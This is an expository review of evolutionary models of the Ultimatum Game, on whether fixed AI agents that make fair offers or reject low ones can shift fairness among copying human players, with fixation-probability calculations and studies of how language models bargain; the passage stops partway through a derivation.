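# Can fixed fair-minded AI agents shift fairness norms among people who play the Ultimatum Game?

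## The Ultimatum Game and how behaviour spreads by copying

The Ultimatum Game is a bargaining experiment for two players. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money. The other, the receiver (some papers write "responder"), either accepts the split, and both take their shares, or rejects it, and both get nothing. In the standard version, the players do not know each other and play only once. Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first Ultimatum Game experiment in 1982. Economists, psychologists and biologists have since used the game to study what people regard as fair and what they will give up to defend it.

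One branch of this research treats fairness as something that spreads. Researchers simulate populations of players who copy whoever earns more, and work out which offers and standards of acceptance survive. Some recent models add AI agents that always offer a fair share or always reject anything less, while the simulated people keep copying. To judge what such agents could change, we need to know how people play without them and what copying alone produces.

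### What theory expects and what people do

A receiver who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, since something is better than nothing. A proposer who expects this should offer the smallest amount the rules allow. In Henrich's (2000) example, $20 is divided in whole dollars, so the proposer offers $1 and keeps $19, and the receiver accepts. Game theorists call this outcome the subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player's plan remains best at every point the game could reach.

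The game has many other equilibria of a weaker kind. If a receiver will reject anything under 40% and the proposer knows it, 40% is the proposer's best offer, and neither player gains by changing only their own plan. The theory excludes this outcome only because a receiver who was offered 30% would lose money by rejecting it.

People regularly carry out such threats. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) reports that the average offer is around 40–50% of the sum and that the most common offer is an equal split. Receivers almost always accept offers of that size. They accept smaller offers less often, and the acceptance rate approaches zero quite quickly below 20%. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Kuilen, 2004), a meta-analysis of 75 results from 37 papers, found that the mean offer was 40% and that receivers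 rejected 16% of all offers. When the sum was larger, people offered a smaller share of it and receivers rejected fewer offers.

Given how often receivers reject offers, proposers earn the most by offering an equal split or something near 40%, according to Güth and Kocher, so a proposer who offers 45% may be fair-minded or simply prudent. Receivers' rejections are harder to explain by self-interest, because someone who turns down a tenth of the sum from a stranger they will never meet again gives up money and gets nothing in the game for it. What people treat as fair also depends on the circumstances. When experimenters auctioned the two roles, and proposers paid about twice as much for theirs as receivers did, equal splits nearly disappeared and offers clustered around a third of the sum.

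### The game with two offers

Most of the models below shrink the game to two possible offers. The main one comes from Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*. They set the sum to 1, the fair offer h to 0.5 and the low offer l to 0.1. A strict receiver rejects the low offer; a lenient receiver accepts both. That leaves four possible meetings:

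| | Strict receiver | Lenient receiver |
|---|---|---|
| **Fair offer (0.5)** | proposer 0.5, receiver 0.5 | proposer 0.5, receiver 0.5 |
| **Low offer (0.1)** | proposer 0, receiver 0 | proposer 0.9, receiver 0.1 |

The paper's table has the same layout, with proposers in the rows and the proposer's payoff first. The paper's text mistakenly assigns the rows to receivers, so anyone who follows it will get the payoffs backwards.

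A proposer's best offer depends on the receivers. The low offer earns the proposer 0.9 from a lenient receiver but nothing from a strict one, while the fair offer earns 0.5 from either. Receivers never earn more by being strict. Both types earn the same from fair offers, and a strict receiver gives up 0.1 by rejecting a low one. This asymmetry between the two roles explains nearly everything that follows.

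Two letters describe the state of the whole human population, the first for proposers and the second for receivers. In HH, every proposer offers 0.5 and every receiver is strict. In HL, every proposer offers 0.5 but every receiver is lenient. In LH, every proposer offers 0.1 and every receiver is strict. In LL, every proposer offers 0.1 and every receiver accepts it.

### Copying, step by step

Song and colleagues keep 100 human proposers and 100 human receivers in separate groups, so that nobody changes role. Each person's payoff is the average over everyone in the opposite role. Behaviour then changes one person at a time. Pick a person at random. Pick a role model from the same role. Compare the two payoffs, and let the person adopt the role model's strategy with probability

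1 / (1 + exp(−β × (role model's payoff − own payoff))).

The selection intensity β sets how strongly payoff differences affect who copies whom. At β = 0, people copy with probability one half, whatever the payoffs. At very high β, they almost always copy someone who earns more and almost never copy someone who earns less.

Suppose all receivers are lenient, and a proposer who offers 0.5 compares payoffs with one who offers 0.1. The first earns 0.5 and the second 0.9, a difference of 0.4. With β = 0.1, the fair proposer copies the low offerer with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.04)), or 0.51. If the low offerer made the comparison instead, it would copy the fair proposer with probability 0.49. The fair proposer's probability of copying rises to 0.60 with β = 1 and 0.98 with β = 10. With β = 100, it is 1 / (1 + exp(−40)), which is only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ below 1, and the probability of copying in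 the other direction is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸.

A single decision matters less than whether a new habit catches on. The fixation probability is the chance that a strategy first used by one person ends up with everyone in that role. Let T⁺(j) be the probability that the number of users rises from j to j + 1 in one step, and T⁻(j) the probability that it falls to j − 1. For a group of N people the fixation probability is

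ρ = 1 / (1 + Σᵢ Πⱼ T⁻(j)/T⁺(j)),

where the sum runs over i from 1 to N − 1 and each product over j from 1 to i. Each ratio compares the chance of losing a user with the chance of gaining one, and the formula strings these ratios together along the whole road from one user to N.

In an all-human population it simplifies. A proposer's payoff depends only on the receivers and a receiver's only on the proposers, so the new strategy has the same payoff advantage d however many people have already taken it up. Every ratio then equals exp(−βd), and

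ρ = (1 − exp(−βd)) / (1 − exp(−βdN)).

When d is zero, the new strategy can take over only by luck, and ρ is 1/N, or 0.01 for a group of 100. For the low offer among lenient receivers, with d = 0.4 and β = 0.1, ρ is 0.040. For the fair offer replacing the low one, it is 0.0008. Selection is weak at the level of individual choices, which split 51 to 49 in this example, but the bias compounds over a hundred people and makes the low offer about fifty times more likely to replace the fair one than the reverse.

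### Why simulated people end up unfair

Copying cannot bring back a strategy that has died out, so Song and colleagues also let people switch strategies at random. These switches are so rare that each strategy introduced this way either takes over or vanishes before the next appears. The population therefore spends nearly all its time in one of the four states, and the long-run prediction is the share of time it spends in each. The table gives the fixation probability for every possible change between states, calculated from Song and colleagues' payoffs with no AI agents present.

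| Change | Payoff gain | ρ at β = 0.1 | ρ of the reverse change | ρ at β = 1 | ρ of the reverse change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH to HL: receivers turn lenient, offers fair | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| HL to LL: offers fall, receivers lenient | 0.4 | 0.040 | 0.0008 | 0.33 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| LH to LL: receivers turn lenient, offers low | 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.006 | 0.10 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| LH to HH: offers rise, receivers strict | 0.5 | 0.049 | 0.0003 | 0.39 | 1 × 10⁻²² |

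Fairness starts to break down among the receivers. While every offer is fair, strict and lenient receivers earn the same, so the group can drift into lenience by chance. A proposer who then tries the low offer earns 0.9, and others copy. Returning to fairness is much harder. In LL, a proposer who raises the offer loses 0.4, and a receiver who turns strict loses 0.1. Although the receiver's loss is smaller, a strict newcomer takes over only about five times in a million at β = 1.

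Song and colleagues describe LL as heavily favoured at β = 0.1 and as a complete trap at β = 1. Solving their equations for the long-run shares supports the second description more than the first. At β = 1 the population spends more than 99.9% of its time in LL, while at β = 0.1 it spends about 56% there and 32% in HH. At β = 0 it would spend a quarter of its time in each state. The uniformly unfair starting point therefore depends on fairly strong selection. Song and colleagues try four values of β, from 0.1 to 100, but fit none of them to data on how people copy.

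Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000) had earlier reached the same result with a different method in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*. They let every player take both roles and used the replicator equation, a deterministic rule under which strategies with above-average payoffs become more common. Players who offer high and accept low lose out to players who offer low and accept low. Players who offer high and demand high do exactly as well as those who offer high and accept low, so the proportions of these two drift. Any starting mixture of the three strategies ends with low offers that everyone accepts.

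### What reverses the result

The most direct remedy is to let strict receivers earn more than lenient ones. Nowak and colleagues supposed that proposers sometimes learn what a receiver has accepted before, and that those who normally offer h then offer known lenient receivers a little less, by an amount a on average. With h = 0.5 and a = 0.05, a lenient receiver among fair proposers would collect 0.45 and a strict one 0.5. However small a is, this replaces the drift that undid fairness with a steady pull towards strictness. The low-offer outcome is still stable, so where the population ends up depends on where it starts. But more starting points lead to the fair outcome, and random disturbances favour it in the long run. If proposers know every receiver's type and offer l to anyone who will accept it, the whole population ends up fair.

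Repeated meetings can also sustain fairness. In *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game*, Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty (2026) keep proposers and receivers in two separate populations, as Song and colleagues do, and confirm that in a single meeting LL can resist a small group of deviants while HH cannot. They then let the same pair meet again with probability δ after each round, which gives 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, and let each side react to the other's last move. In short relationships, fairness can persist when both roles are filled by "compliers", players who match whatever the partner did last time. Past a critical length, it can persist when complying proposers meet receivers who demand the fair share every time. A strict receiver facing a complier gets a better offer in the next round, so rejection brings a later benefit, much as a reputation does.

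Another line of work keeps the game anonymous and one-shot but adds error to learning. In *Learning To Be Imperfect*, Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) modelled two very large populations, proposers and receivers, dividing 40 units, with a small fraction of learners picking up a strategy suited to some other game. When 1% of proposers made this mistake, the most common offer settled at 9 units if 10% of receivers also made it, 7 if 1% did, 3 if 0.1% did, and the minimum of 1 if 0.01% did. When almost nobody makes low offers, being ready to reject them barely reduces a receiver's payoff, so careless learning can keep a good number of rejecters in the population, which makes low offers a poor choice for proposers. Gale and colleagues argue that receivers will be more careless than proposers near the low-offer outcome, because they have little at stake there.

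In their two-offer version, a high offer pays each player 2, and an accepted low offer pays the proposer 3 and the receiver 1. The high-offer outcome survives small errors only if the receivers' error rate is more than about 5.8 times the proposers'. A low offer must also earn the proposer less than a high one when half the receivers reject it. Song's payoffs narrowly meet this second condition, since the low offer would average 0.45 against 0.5. Even so, 9 units out of 40 is 22.5%, well short of an even split. Gale and colleagues warn against reading much into the number, and they expect the low-offer outcome to prevail in the extremely long run.

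*Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game* (Rand, Tarnita and colleagues, 2013) places the error in the copying itself. Each of its 100 simulated players has an offer and a minimum demand between 0 and 1, and selection is weak enough for luck to matter. For a range of settings, the average offer lay between 0.3 and 0.5 and the average demand between 0.2 and 0.35, which matches the human averages. Part of the explanation is that rejecting a low offer can leave a player ahead of a rival. Suppose a player who offers and demands 0.4 meets one who offers and demands 0.3. The second player accepts the first's offer, so the first gets 0.6 and the second 0.4. The first player rejects the second's offer, so neither earns anything more. The first player ends up ahead, though both would have earned more had the first accepted. Rand and colleagues report that their results also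 hold with separate populations of proposers and receivers.

They also ran an online experiment with 140 people and $0.40 at stake. Participants who said it was less clear who around them was successful made higher offers and higher demands, as weak selection would suggest. Those who found first impressions less reliable offered more but did not demand more, which fits the model's prediction for frequent random switching. These are correlations with answers to two survey questions, and many other differences between people could produce them.

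### How well the noisy models fit

Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, rebuilt both noisy models and found that most of the fairness came from the way new strategies enter. In the original models, a new strategy's offer or demand is drawn uniformly from the permitted range, so it averages about half the sum. Selection lowers offers and demands towards zero, new strategies raise them again, and the population settles in between. When Akdeniz and van Veelen made new strategies differ only slightly from the ones they replaced, average offers and demands dropped considerably. Weakening selection enough will always raise them again, but only because a population drifting at random averages half the sum.

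Akdeniz and van Veelen's second test used data from people. If rejection only ever costs money, a demand of zero should be the most common, and each higher demand should be rarer than the last. They pooled eight experiments that had recorded people's minimum acceptable offers, and found more demands between a quarter and half of the sum than below a quarter. This counts against any model in which rejecting never brings a benefit, including the anonymous two-offer game. Models in which others can recognise a strict receiver are consistent with the result. In their own version, demands can rise even if recognition is intermittent and imperfect.

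This seems the stronger account of where human strictness comes from, and it affects what to expect of AI agents. When strict people already benefit through reputation or repeated dealing, a population has some support for fairness without AI agents. The simulated population of Song and colleagues has no such support, so any lasting fairness beyond what chance produces has to come from the agents.

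### Who the "humans" are

The "humans" in all these models are rules for copying others. Gale and colleagues describe their players as stimulus-response mechanisms that do not optimise and have no fixed preferences. In Song's model, a human receiver is a label, strict or lenient, that changes according to the formula above. The model leaves out any resentment at an offer of 0.1 and any difference between copying a person and copying a machine. Song and colleagues suggest in their discussion that strict agents work by exploiting people's aversion to coming off worse than others, but their payoffs count only money and include no such aversion. The agents can therefore affect behaviour in the model only by changing what players earn and whom they can copy.

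The starting point is also artificial. In LL every proposer offers a tenth of the sum and every receiver accepts it, but few real proposers would risk such a low offer, and people in experiments nearly always refuse it. Real groups also mix generous and stingy proposers with strict and lenient receivers, whereas under the rare-switching assumption everyone in a role behaves identically almost all the time. A predicted move from LL to HH therefore has no direct counterpart in an ordinary group of people, who already offer 40% or more. In such a group one could look for smaller changes, such as average offers moving closer to half, receivers raising the least they will accept, or an existing norm lasting under conditions that would otherwise weaken it.

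## Choosing what the fixed agents do

An AI player told to be "always fair" offers h to everyone as a proposer and accepts fair offers as a receiver, but the instruction doesn't specify whether it should accept or reject low offers. The two versions behave the same way in a group where every offer is fair. Once someone makes a low offer, the version that rejects it discourages people from making more, while the version that accepts it encourages them.

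A fixed agent is an AI player whose strategy never changes, whatever it earns and whatever the people around it do. Song and colleagues use the name Samaritan for two such agents: a proposer that always offers h, and a receiver that always rejects l. The Samaritan receiver is therefore strict, in the same sense as a strict person. A lenient AI receiver, which takes whatever anyone offers, is equally fixed and may seem kinder, but it is not a Samaritan. (Song's Discriminatory agents, which offer h only to receivers they predict to be strict, adjust to the person they meet and need separate treatment.)

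### What lenient agents do to the low offer

Take N human receivers, k of them strict, and add M AI receivers. If the agents are strict, only the N − k lenient people accept a low offer, so it earns the proposer on average

(1 − l)(N − k) / (N + M).

This is Song and colleagues' formula. They do not model lenient agents, but the change is simple. The M agents now count among those who accept, and a low offer earns

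(1 − l)(N − k + M) / (N + M).

Suppose half of 100 human receivers are strict, with h = 0.5 and l = 0.1 as before. A fair offer always earns 0.50. The table shows what a low offer earns.

| AI receivers added | Low offer earns, agents strict | Low offer earns, agents lenient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.68 |

Without agents, fair offers pay slightly better than low ones, so players tend to copy them. Thirteen lenient agents are enough to reverse this. They never make low offers themselves, but they accept them, which makes low offers profitable for other people.

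The harm lenient agents do depends on how many people are strict. In LL everyone already accepts the low offer, so it earns 0.9 with or without lenient agents. If all 100 people are strict, the low offer pays better than the fair one only when there are more than 125 lenient agents. People in experiments often refuse a tenth of the sum. If 60 of the 100 refused it, the low offer would pay better only with more than 35 lenient agents. Fewer would be enough if proposers could tell which receivers were agents and make low offers only to them.

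The two-offer game also can't show how strict an agent should be. Any receiver that demands more than 0.1 and no more than 0.5 counts as strict, because it rejects the low offer and accepts the high one. When proposers can offer any amount, the exact demand matters. Against an agent that demands 0.2, the most profitable offer is 0.2. An agent that demands 0.5 would reject the offers of 0.4 that are normal among people, and both sides would lose money over a split that most human receivers accept.

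### Agents that play both roles

Song's agents keep one role permanently, as an employer or a regulator might. In *Evolution of Collective Fairness in Hybrid Populations of Humans and Agents* (Santos, Pacheco and colleagues, 2019), every player can take either role. A strategy therefore consists of the offer a player makes and the lowest offer it accepts. Each has two possible values, which gives four strategies. The paper's names for these strategies are useful for describing any agent that plays both roles.

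The table also shows a person's average earnings from meeting each kind of agent in the two-player game, assuming they play each role half the time, with h = 0.5 and l = 0.1.

| Fixed agent | Offers | Given a low offer | Pro-social person earns | Generous person earns | Asocial person earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-social (h, h) | 0.5 | rejects | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Generous (h, l) | 0.5 | accepts | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
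| Asocial (l, l) | 0.1 | accepts | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Paradoxical (l, h) | 0.1 | rejects | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Nobody gains more from a Generous agent than an Asocial person, who gets half the sum as receiver and keeps 0.9 of it as proposer. Replacing that agent with a Pro-social one cuts the Asocial person's earnings from 0.70 to 0.25 and leaves everyone else's unchanged. Paradoxical agents also make low offers unprofitable, but they make low offers themselves. People earn more by accepting those offers than by rejecting them, so a Generous person does better against Paradoxical agents than a Pro-social person does.

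Santos and colleagues leave out the Paradoxical strategy, as Nowak and colleagues did before them, and make all their fixed agents Pro-social. Each agent makes fair offers as a proposer and rejects low offers as a receiver. They find that a small number of these agents can spread fairness, but their result does not separate the effect of the fair offers from the effect of the rejections.

### Numbers, visibility and disclosure

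Agents can join a group or replace people in it. Song and colleagues add agents to 100 humans in a role, so 50 agents make up a third of that role. Santos and colleagues keep the population fixed at 100, so 50 agents would make up half. Replacing people also removes their behavior from the group. In the example above, adding 20 lenient agents raises the low offer's earnings from 0.45 to 0.53, while replacing 20 strict people with those agents raises them to 0.63. A firm that automates its negotiators is closer to replacing people than to adding agents, so the effect on fairness depends partly on which negotiators it replaces.

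In both models people can copy the agents as well as each other, which gives an agent a second way to influence them. In HH without agents, a lenient newcomer takes over with probability 0.01. Adding one lenient agent raises this probability to 0.19. The agent is one more lenient player to copy and never changes, so when i people are lenient, the chance of losing one relative to the chance of gaining one is i/(i + 1) instead of 1 in the fixation formula. The agent also lowers the chance that a strict newcomer takes over a lenient group while offers are fair, from 0.01 to 0.002. A single strict agent has exactly the opposite effect.

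If people cannot observe the agents well enough to copy them, the agents can influence people only through payoffs. Strict AI receivers would still make low offers less profitable, but human receivers would keep drifting between strictness and lenience whenever offers were fair. Hidden AI proposers would have even less effect. They would not directly influence human proposers, whose earnings depend only on the receivers. Fair AI proposers would only reduce the number of low offers that receivers get.

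Neither model distinguishes between an agent that people recognise as AI and one they take for a person. A rejection costs the proposer the same either way, and people copy both equally readily. Experiments are needed to show whether real people also respond to both in the same way. An experiment can disclose that an agent is AI and still keep participants anonymous. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants are told about a language model that divides $10 on someone's behalf, and neither side learns who the other is.

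### How language models play

A few lines of code can make a fixed agent that always rejects offers below h and accepts the rest. But many of the AI systems that might bargain with people are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their offers and rejections come from training and from the prompt, the text that sets out the task, rather than from rules that someone wrote into them, so researchers have to find out how each model plays.

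Many language models look fair as proposers. Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025), in *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, gave three models the instructions from an earlier experiment on people, with 100 coins to divide. GPT-4o's offers centred on 40, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's peaked at 50, and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered 40 almost every time. As receivers, all three accepted nearly any offer above 20. A proposer who knew this could offer slightly more than 20 and keep almost 80.

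Google's small Gemma-7B model came closer still to the Generous pattern. In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) had it divide sums of 2 to 10 units. Its average offers were 46–48%, and it accepted any positive offer. They also estimated how strongly its choices reflected an aversion to getting less than the other player and an aversion to getting more. The estimates were 0.45 for getting less and 0.54 for getting more. People typically show the opposite order, with estimates of 0.6–1.0 for getting less and 0.2–0.3 for getting more.

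Rejection thresholds differ between models, even those from the same developer. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared ordinary models with "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. They ran each model 100 times. The lowest share accepted averaged 10% for GPT-4o and 7% for OpenAI's reasoning model o1, a difference that could be chance. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 had a clearly higher average than its ordinary model V3, at 22% compared with 10%. A model that averages 10% or less will in many trials accept an offer of 0.1, which a strict receiver has to refuse. R1 would usually refuse that offer, but would accept a quarter of the sum.

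*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) reports the widest spread in average offers, from 20% to 60%, across twelve models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. The study also gave each model, as receiver, a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50 points out of 100. Qwen3-8B accepted all of them. Qwen1.5-7B and Gemma-2 rejected essentially all of them, and because they punish fair proposers too, they are neither strict nor lenient. In another version, a receiver who rejected an offer got 40 points. A fixed agent would have kept the same minimum acceptable offer, but Qwen2.5-14B's fell from 33 to 10 even though rejecting had become more profitable. These results are weak evidence about the much larger models that companies sell, but they show that a model's offers don't reliably predict which offers it will accept.

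Even a fair offer can depend on how the receiver is expected to respond. *How does AI Distribute the pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) varied the stakes and whether the opponent was a human or an AI, and found that models' choices differed widely but were predictable from those two factors. The research brief on the study describes three modes of play. In one, models keep as much as they can and accept minimal amounts. In another, they play much as people do and reject low offers. In the third, they give away considerably more than half. Araujo and Uhlig attribute these large offers to the risk of rejection, which suggests that a model might offer less to a receiver it expected to accept anything.

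Other models seem to ignore the risk of rejection. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (2026) compares ten leading models' offers in the Ultimatum Game with what they give in the Dictator Game, where the receiver cannot refuse. Only five offered more in the Ultimatum Game. Four of the ten were consistently more generous than people, two were consistently less generous, and the other four were more generous at some stakes and less generous at others. A fixed agent should offer the same share whatever the stakes.

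### What prompts and repetition change

The wording of a prompt can turn one kind of agent into another. When Kitadai and colleagues gave each simulated player a persona based on the measured traits of a real survey respondent, the models rejected unfair offers more often and came closer to human receivers. Their offers changed less predictably. GPT-4o's and Gemini's shifted towards 50, while Claude's spread out below it. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing one word in the prompt changed how much Llama-3.1-8B gave away in the Dictator Game. It gave 49% when the prompt called the player generous and 22% when it called the player selfish. Zhang and colleagues then kept the prompt neutral and changed the model's internal activity along the direction that separated the generous prompt from the selfish one.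 In the Ultimatum Game, this raised or lowered the model's offers and minimum acceptable offers together. Such a method could in principle make a model more Pro-social without making it merely Generous.

Telling a model to be fair may still fail, or backfire. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) studied a cooperation game, not the Ultimatum Game. When payoffs were fractions below one, Gemini and Claude cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to cooperate. Qwen and Grok did so at every scale tested. Song's game divides a sum of 1, so copying its payoffs directly into a prompt would introduce such fractions. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) questions earlier persona results in the Dictator Game more generally, because many of those studies ignored the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the task) and the effect of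 slight rewording. Bin Tareaf found that reversing the order in which two actions were listed cut one model's cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by 58 percentage points.

Language models can also change their behavior as they play. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025), 300 pairs of language-model agents played ten rounds. The average offer fell from 40 out of 100 to 26.9. Rejections peaked at 19% in round seven and fell to about 2% by the end. Agents like these resemble the adaptive people in Song's model more than its fixed agents.

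Language models are not reliable substitutes for those people either. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict human choices in games and surveys, along with traits such as personality and age. The leading general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reproduced only 53–70% of the spread in human answers. A simulated crowd of this kind would be too uniform, and a researcher who tested fixed agents on it could easily misjudge how many strict receivers a real group contains.

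The safest way to build a dependable strict receiver is therefore to have ordinary code compare each offer with the threshold and to use the language model only for conversation. If the model makes the decisions, its designer has to measure its offers and rejections separately, using the same wording and stakes it will face in play, and repeat the measurements for each new version.

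## Working out the pull on human proposers and on human receivers

Song and colleagues' 100 human proposers and 100 human receivers are joined by M_P AI proposers that always offer h and M_R AI receivers that always reject l. The agents can influence people by changing what each strategy earns and by being fixed examples to copy. People copy only within their own role, and earn money only from the opposite role. Each kind of agent therefore gives people in the same role an example to copy, and changes what strategies earn for people in the opposite role.

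| | Effect on human proposers | Effect on human receivers |
|---|---|---|
| **AI proposers** | Role models for fair offers; earnings unchanged | Strictness costs less; no new role models |
| **AI receivers** | Low offers earn less; no new role models | Role models for strictness; earnings unchanged |

### What a low offer earns

A fair offer always earns the proposer 1 − h. With k_R of the N human receivers strict, a low offer earns on average, as before,

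(1 − l) × (N − k_R) / (N + M_R).

Write s for the share of all receivers, human and AI, who are strict. The two offers earn the same when 1 − h = (1 − l)(1 − s), which gives the break-even share

s = (h − l) / (1 − l).

With h = 0.5 and l = 0.1, this threshold is 0.4/0.9, or 44.4%. Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak (2001), in *Reward and Punishment in Minigames*, found the same threshold in a version where everyone plays both roles. In their interpretation, making the fair offer costs a proposer h − l, the extra amount given away, and having a low offer rejected works like a fine of 1 − l. The fair offer pays more once the chance of the fine, multiplied by its size, exceeds the cost.

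When all 100 human receivers are lenient, the agents have to supply the whole 44.4%. That takes N(h − l)/(1 − h) = 80 agents, out of 180 receivers in total. Each strict person reduces the number of agents needed by 1.8, because a person who turns strict adds one receiver who rejects low offers and removes one who accepts them. If 20 of the 100 people are strict, 44 agents are enough, and if 40 are strict, 8 are enough.

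The next table shows how the pull on proposers changes as the number of agents increases, when every human receiver is lenient and β = 1. The last two columns give the fixation probability of a fair offer in a group that makes low offers, and of a low offer in a group that makes fair ones.

| AI receivers | Strict share | Low offer earns | Fair offer takes over | Low offer takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
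| 0 | 0% | 0.90 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.33 |
| 20 | 17% | 0.75 | 4 × 10⁻¹² | 0.22 |
| 40 | 29% | 0.64 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.13 |
| 60 | 38% | 0.56 | 0.0001 | 0.06 |
| 80 | 44% | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.0003 |

Adding the first 40 agents makes a fair takeover tens of billions of times more likely, but it still almost never happens. Stronger selection makes the shift around the break-even point more abrupt. With 100 agents, the fair offer's chance of taking over rises from 0.05 at β = 1 to 0.39 at β = 10 and 0.99 at β = 100. With 60 agents, the low offer becomes almost certain to take over at β = 100.

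Real proposers seem to respond to what receivers will accept. Akdeniz and van Veelen cite cross-cultural experiments in which a population's offers correlate with the offer that would earn proposers the most in that population. This part of the model predicts that correlation, with proposers copying whoever earns more, but they could also get there by reasoning or by following local custom.

### AI proposers as role models

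Since AI proposers leave human proposers' earnings unchanged, all they can do is give them more fair players to copy.

Suppose j of the 100 human proposers make fair offers. The group gains another when someone who makes low offers copies one of the j people or one of the M_P agents. It loses one when a fair person copies someone who makes low offers, and the agents play no part in that. The chance of losing one, relative to the chance of gaining one, is therefore

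j / (j + M_P) × exp(0.4β).

Multiplying these ratios from j = 1 to 99 and inverting the result shows how much more likely a fair offer is to take over a low-offering group than the reverse:

C(99 + M_P, M_P) × exp(−0.4β × 99).

C(n, m) is the binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose m things from n. The first factor measures the pull of the role models, and the second measures the pull of the money.

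At β = 0.1, one agent is enough to make a fair offer more likely to take over than a low one. The agent favours the fair offer by a factor of 100, while money favours the low offer by a factor of about 52, so their probabilities of taking over are 0.045 and 0.024 respectively. At β = 1, money favours the low offer by a factor of 1.6 × 10¹⁷, and it takes at least fourteen agents to outweigh this. At β = 10, the low offer is still nearly 10²⁹ times more likely to take over than the fair one even with 1,000 agents. About 2,000 agents would be needed to outweigh the effect of money at β = 10, and nearly 10¹⁹ at β = 100.

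The figure of 14 overstates how useful AI proposers are. With 14 agents, β = 1 and j people making fair offers, gaining a fair proposer is more likely than losing one only while (j + 14)/j is greater than exp(0.4), or 1.49. This holds up to j = 28, so copying tends to add fair people below that number and remove them above it. The group therefore settles at roughly 28 people making fair offers and 72 making low ones, and only a long run of luck will make it unanimous. Under Song's copying rule, reaching unanimity takes on the order of a hundred million individual decisions, or a million per person.

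Nakajima and Masuda (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics in finite populations with zealots*, found the same divide in two-strategy games with fixed players, using a somewhat different copying rule in which people pick role models in proportion to what they earn. If the fixed players outweigh the payoff disadvantage at every mix of strategies, the time their strategy takes to spread through the population grows roughly as N ln N. Otherwise, it grows exponentially with population size. Under Song's rule, AI proposers facing lenient receivers reach the fast regime with 49 agents at β = 1 and about 5,300 at β = 10.

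### What strictness costs a receiver

Strictness costs a receiver money only when a human proposer makes a low offer. If k_P of the N human proposers are fair, the average cost is

l × (N − k_P) / (N + M_P).

The cost is 0.1 when there are no AI proposers and every human proposer makes low offers. It falls to 0.05 when half of the proposers are fair and to 0.001 when 99 in 100 are, and it reaches zero only when all of them are.

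AI proposers reduce the payoff a receiver loses by being strict, because they lower the proportion of low offers a receiver gets. Adding 100 AI proposers to 100 people who make low offers halves this loss to 0.05. At β = 1, this raises a strict newcomer's chance of taking over from about 0.000005 to 0.0003. More AI proposers raise it further, but never above 0.01, the probability from chance alone. AI receivers do not appear in the formula because receivers earn nothing from one another.

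Raising the low offer, l, gives proposers more reason to be fair but receivers less reason to be strict. If l rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the break-even number of AI receivers falls from 80 to 40, because proposers give up less by making the fair offer. But receivers give up to three times as much by being strict. Song and colleagues found that, averaged over many settings, raising l made the fully fair state less common. This loss of fairness has to come from the receivers, because a proposer whose low offer is accepted keeps 1 − l, which falls as l rises. The paper's explanation, that a higher l makes low offers more rewarding for proposers, is therefore wrong.

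Even rare low offers gradually reduce the share of strict receivers. In Gale and colleagues' two-offer model, the pull on receivers towards accepting low offers is proportional to the share of proposers who make them, so it is weak when nearly all proposers are fair, but it never reverses. According to Sigmund and colleagues, a few low offers introduced by accident soon disappear while the share of strict receivers is above the break-even point, because low offers then earn less than fair ones. Before those offers disappear, lenient receivers accept some of them and strict receivers reject some and earn nothing, so the strict share falls slightly. Together with chance, these small losses eventually take the strict share below the break-even point, and the next low offers spread.

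### Drift when a role model never converts

Once every offer is fair, receivers who compare payoffs copy with probability one half, whatever the value of β. Physicists call this kind of drift the voter model, in which people copy each other's opinions at random. *The multi-allelic Moran process as a multi-zealot voter model* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) studies a version in which some voters never change their minds. Without such voters, an opinion's chance of taking over equals its starting share, so if one receiver in 100 is strict, strictness takes over with probability 0.01.

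Now add one AI receiver to a group of lenient people, with every proposer fair, and let one person turn strict. When i people are strict, the chance of losing one relative to the chance of gaining one is i/(i + 1), just as it was for lenient people beside a lenient agent. In the fixation formula, the product of these ratios from 1 to i is

1/2 × 2/3 × … × i/(i + 1) = 1/(i + 1),

and the probability that strictness takes over is

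1 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) = 1/5.187 = 0.193.

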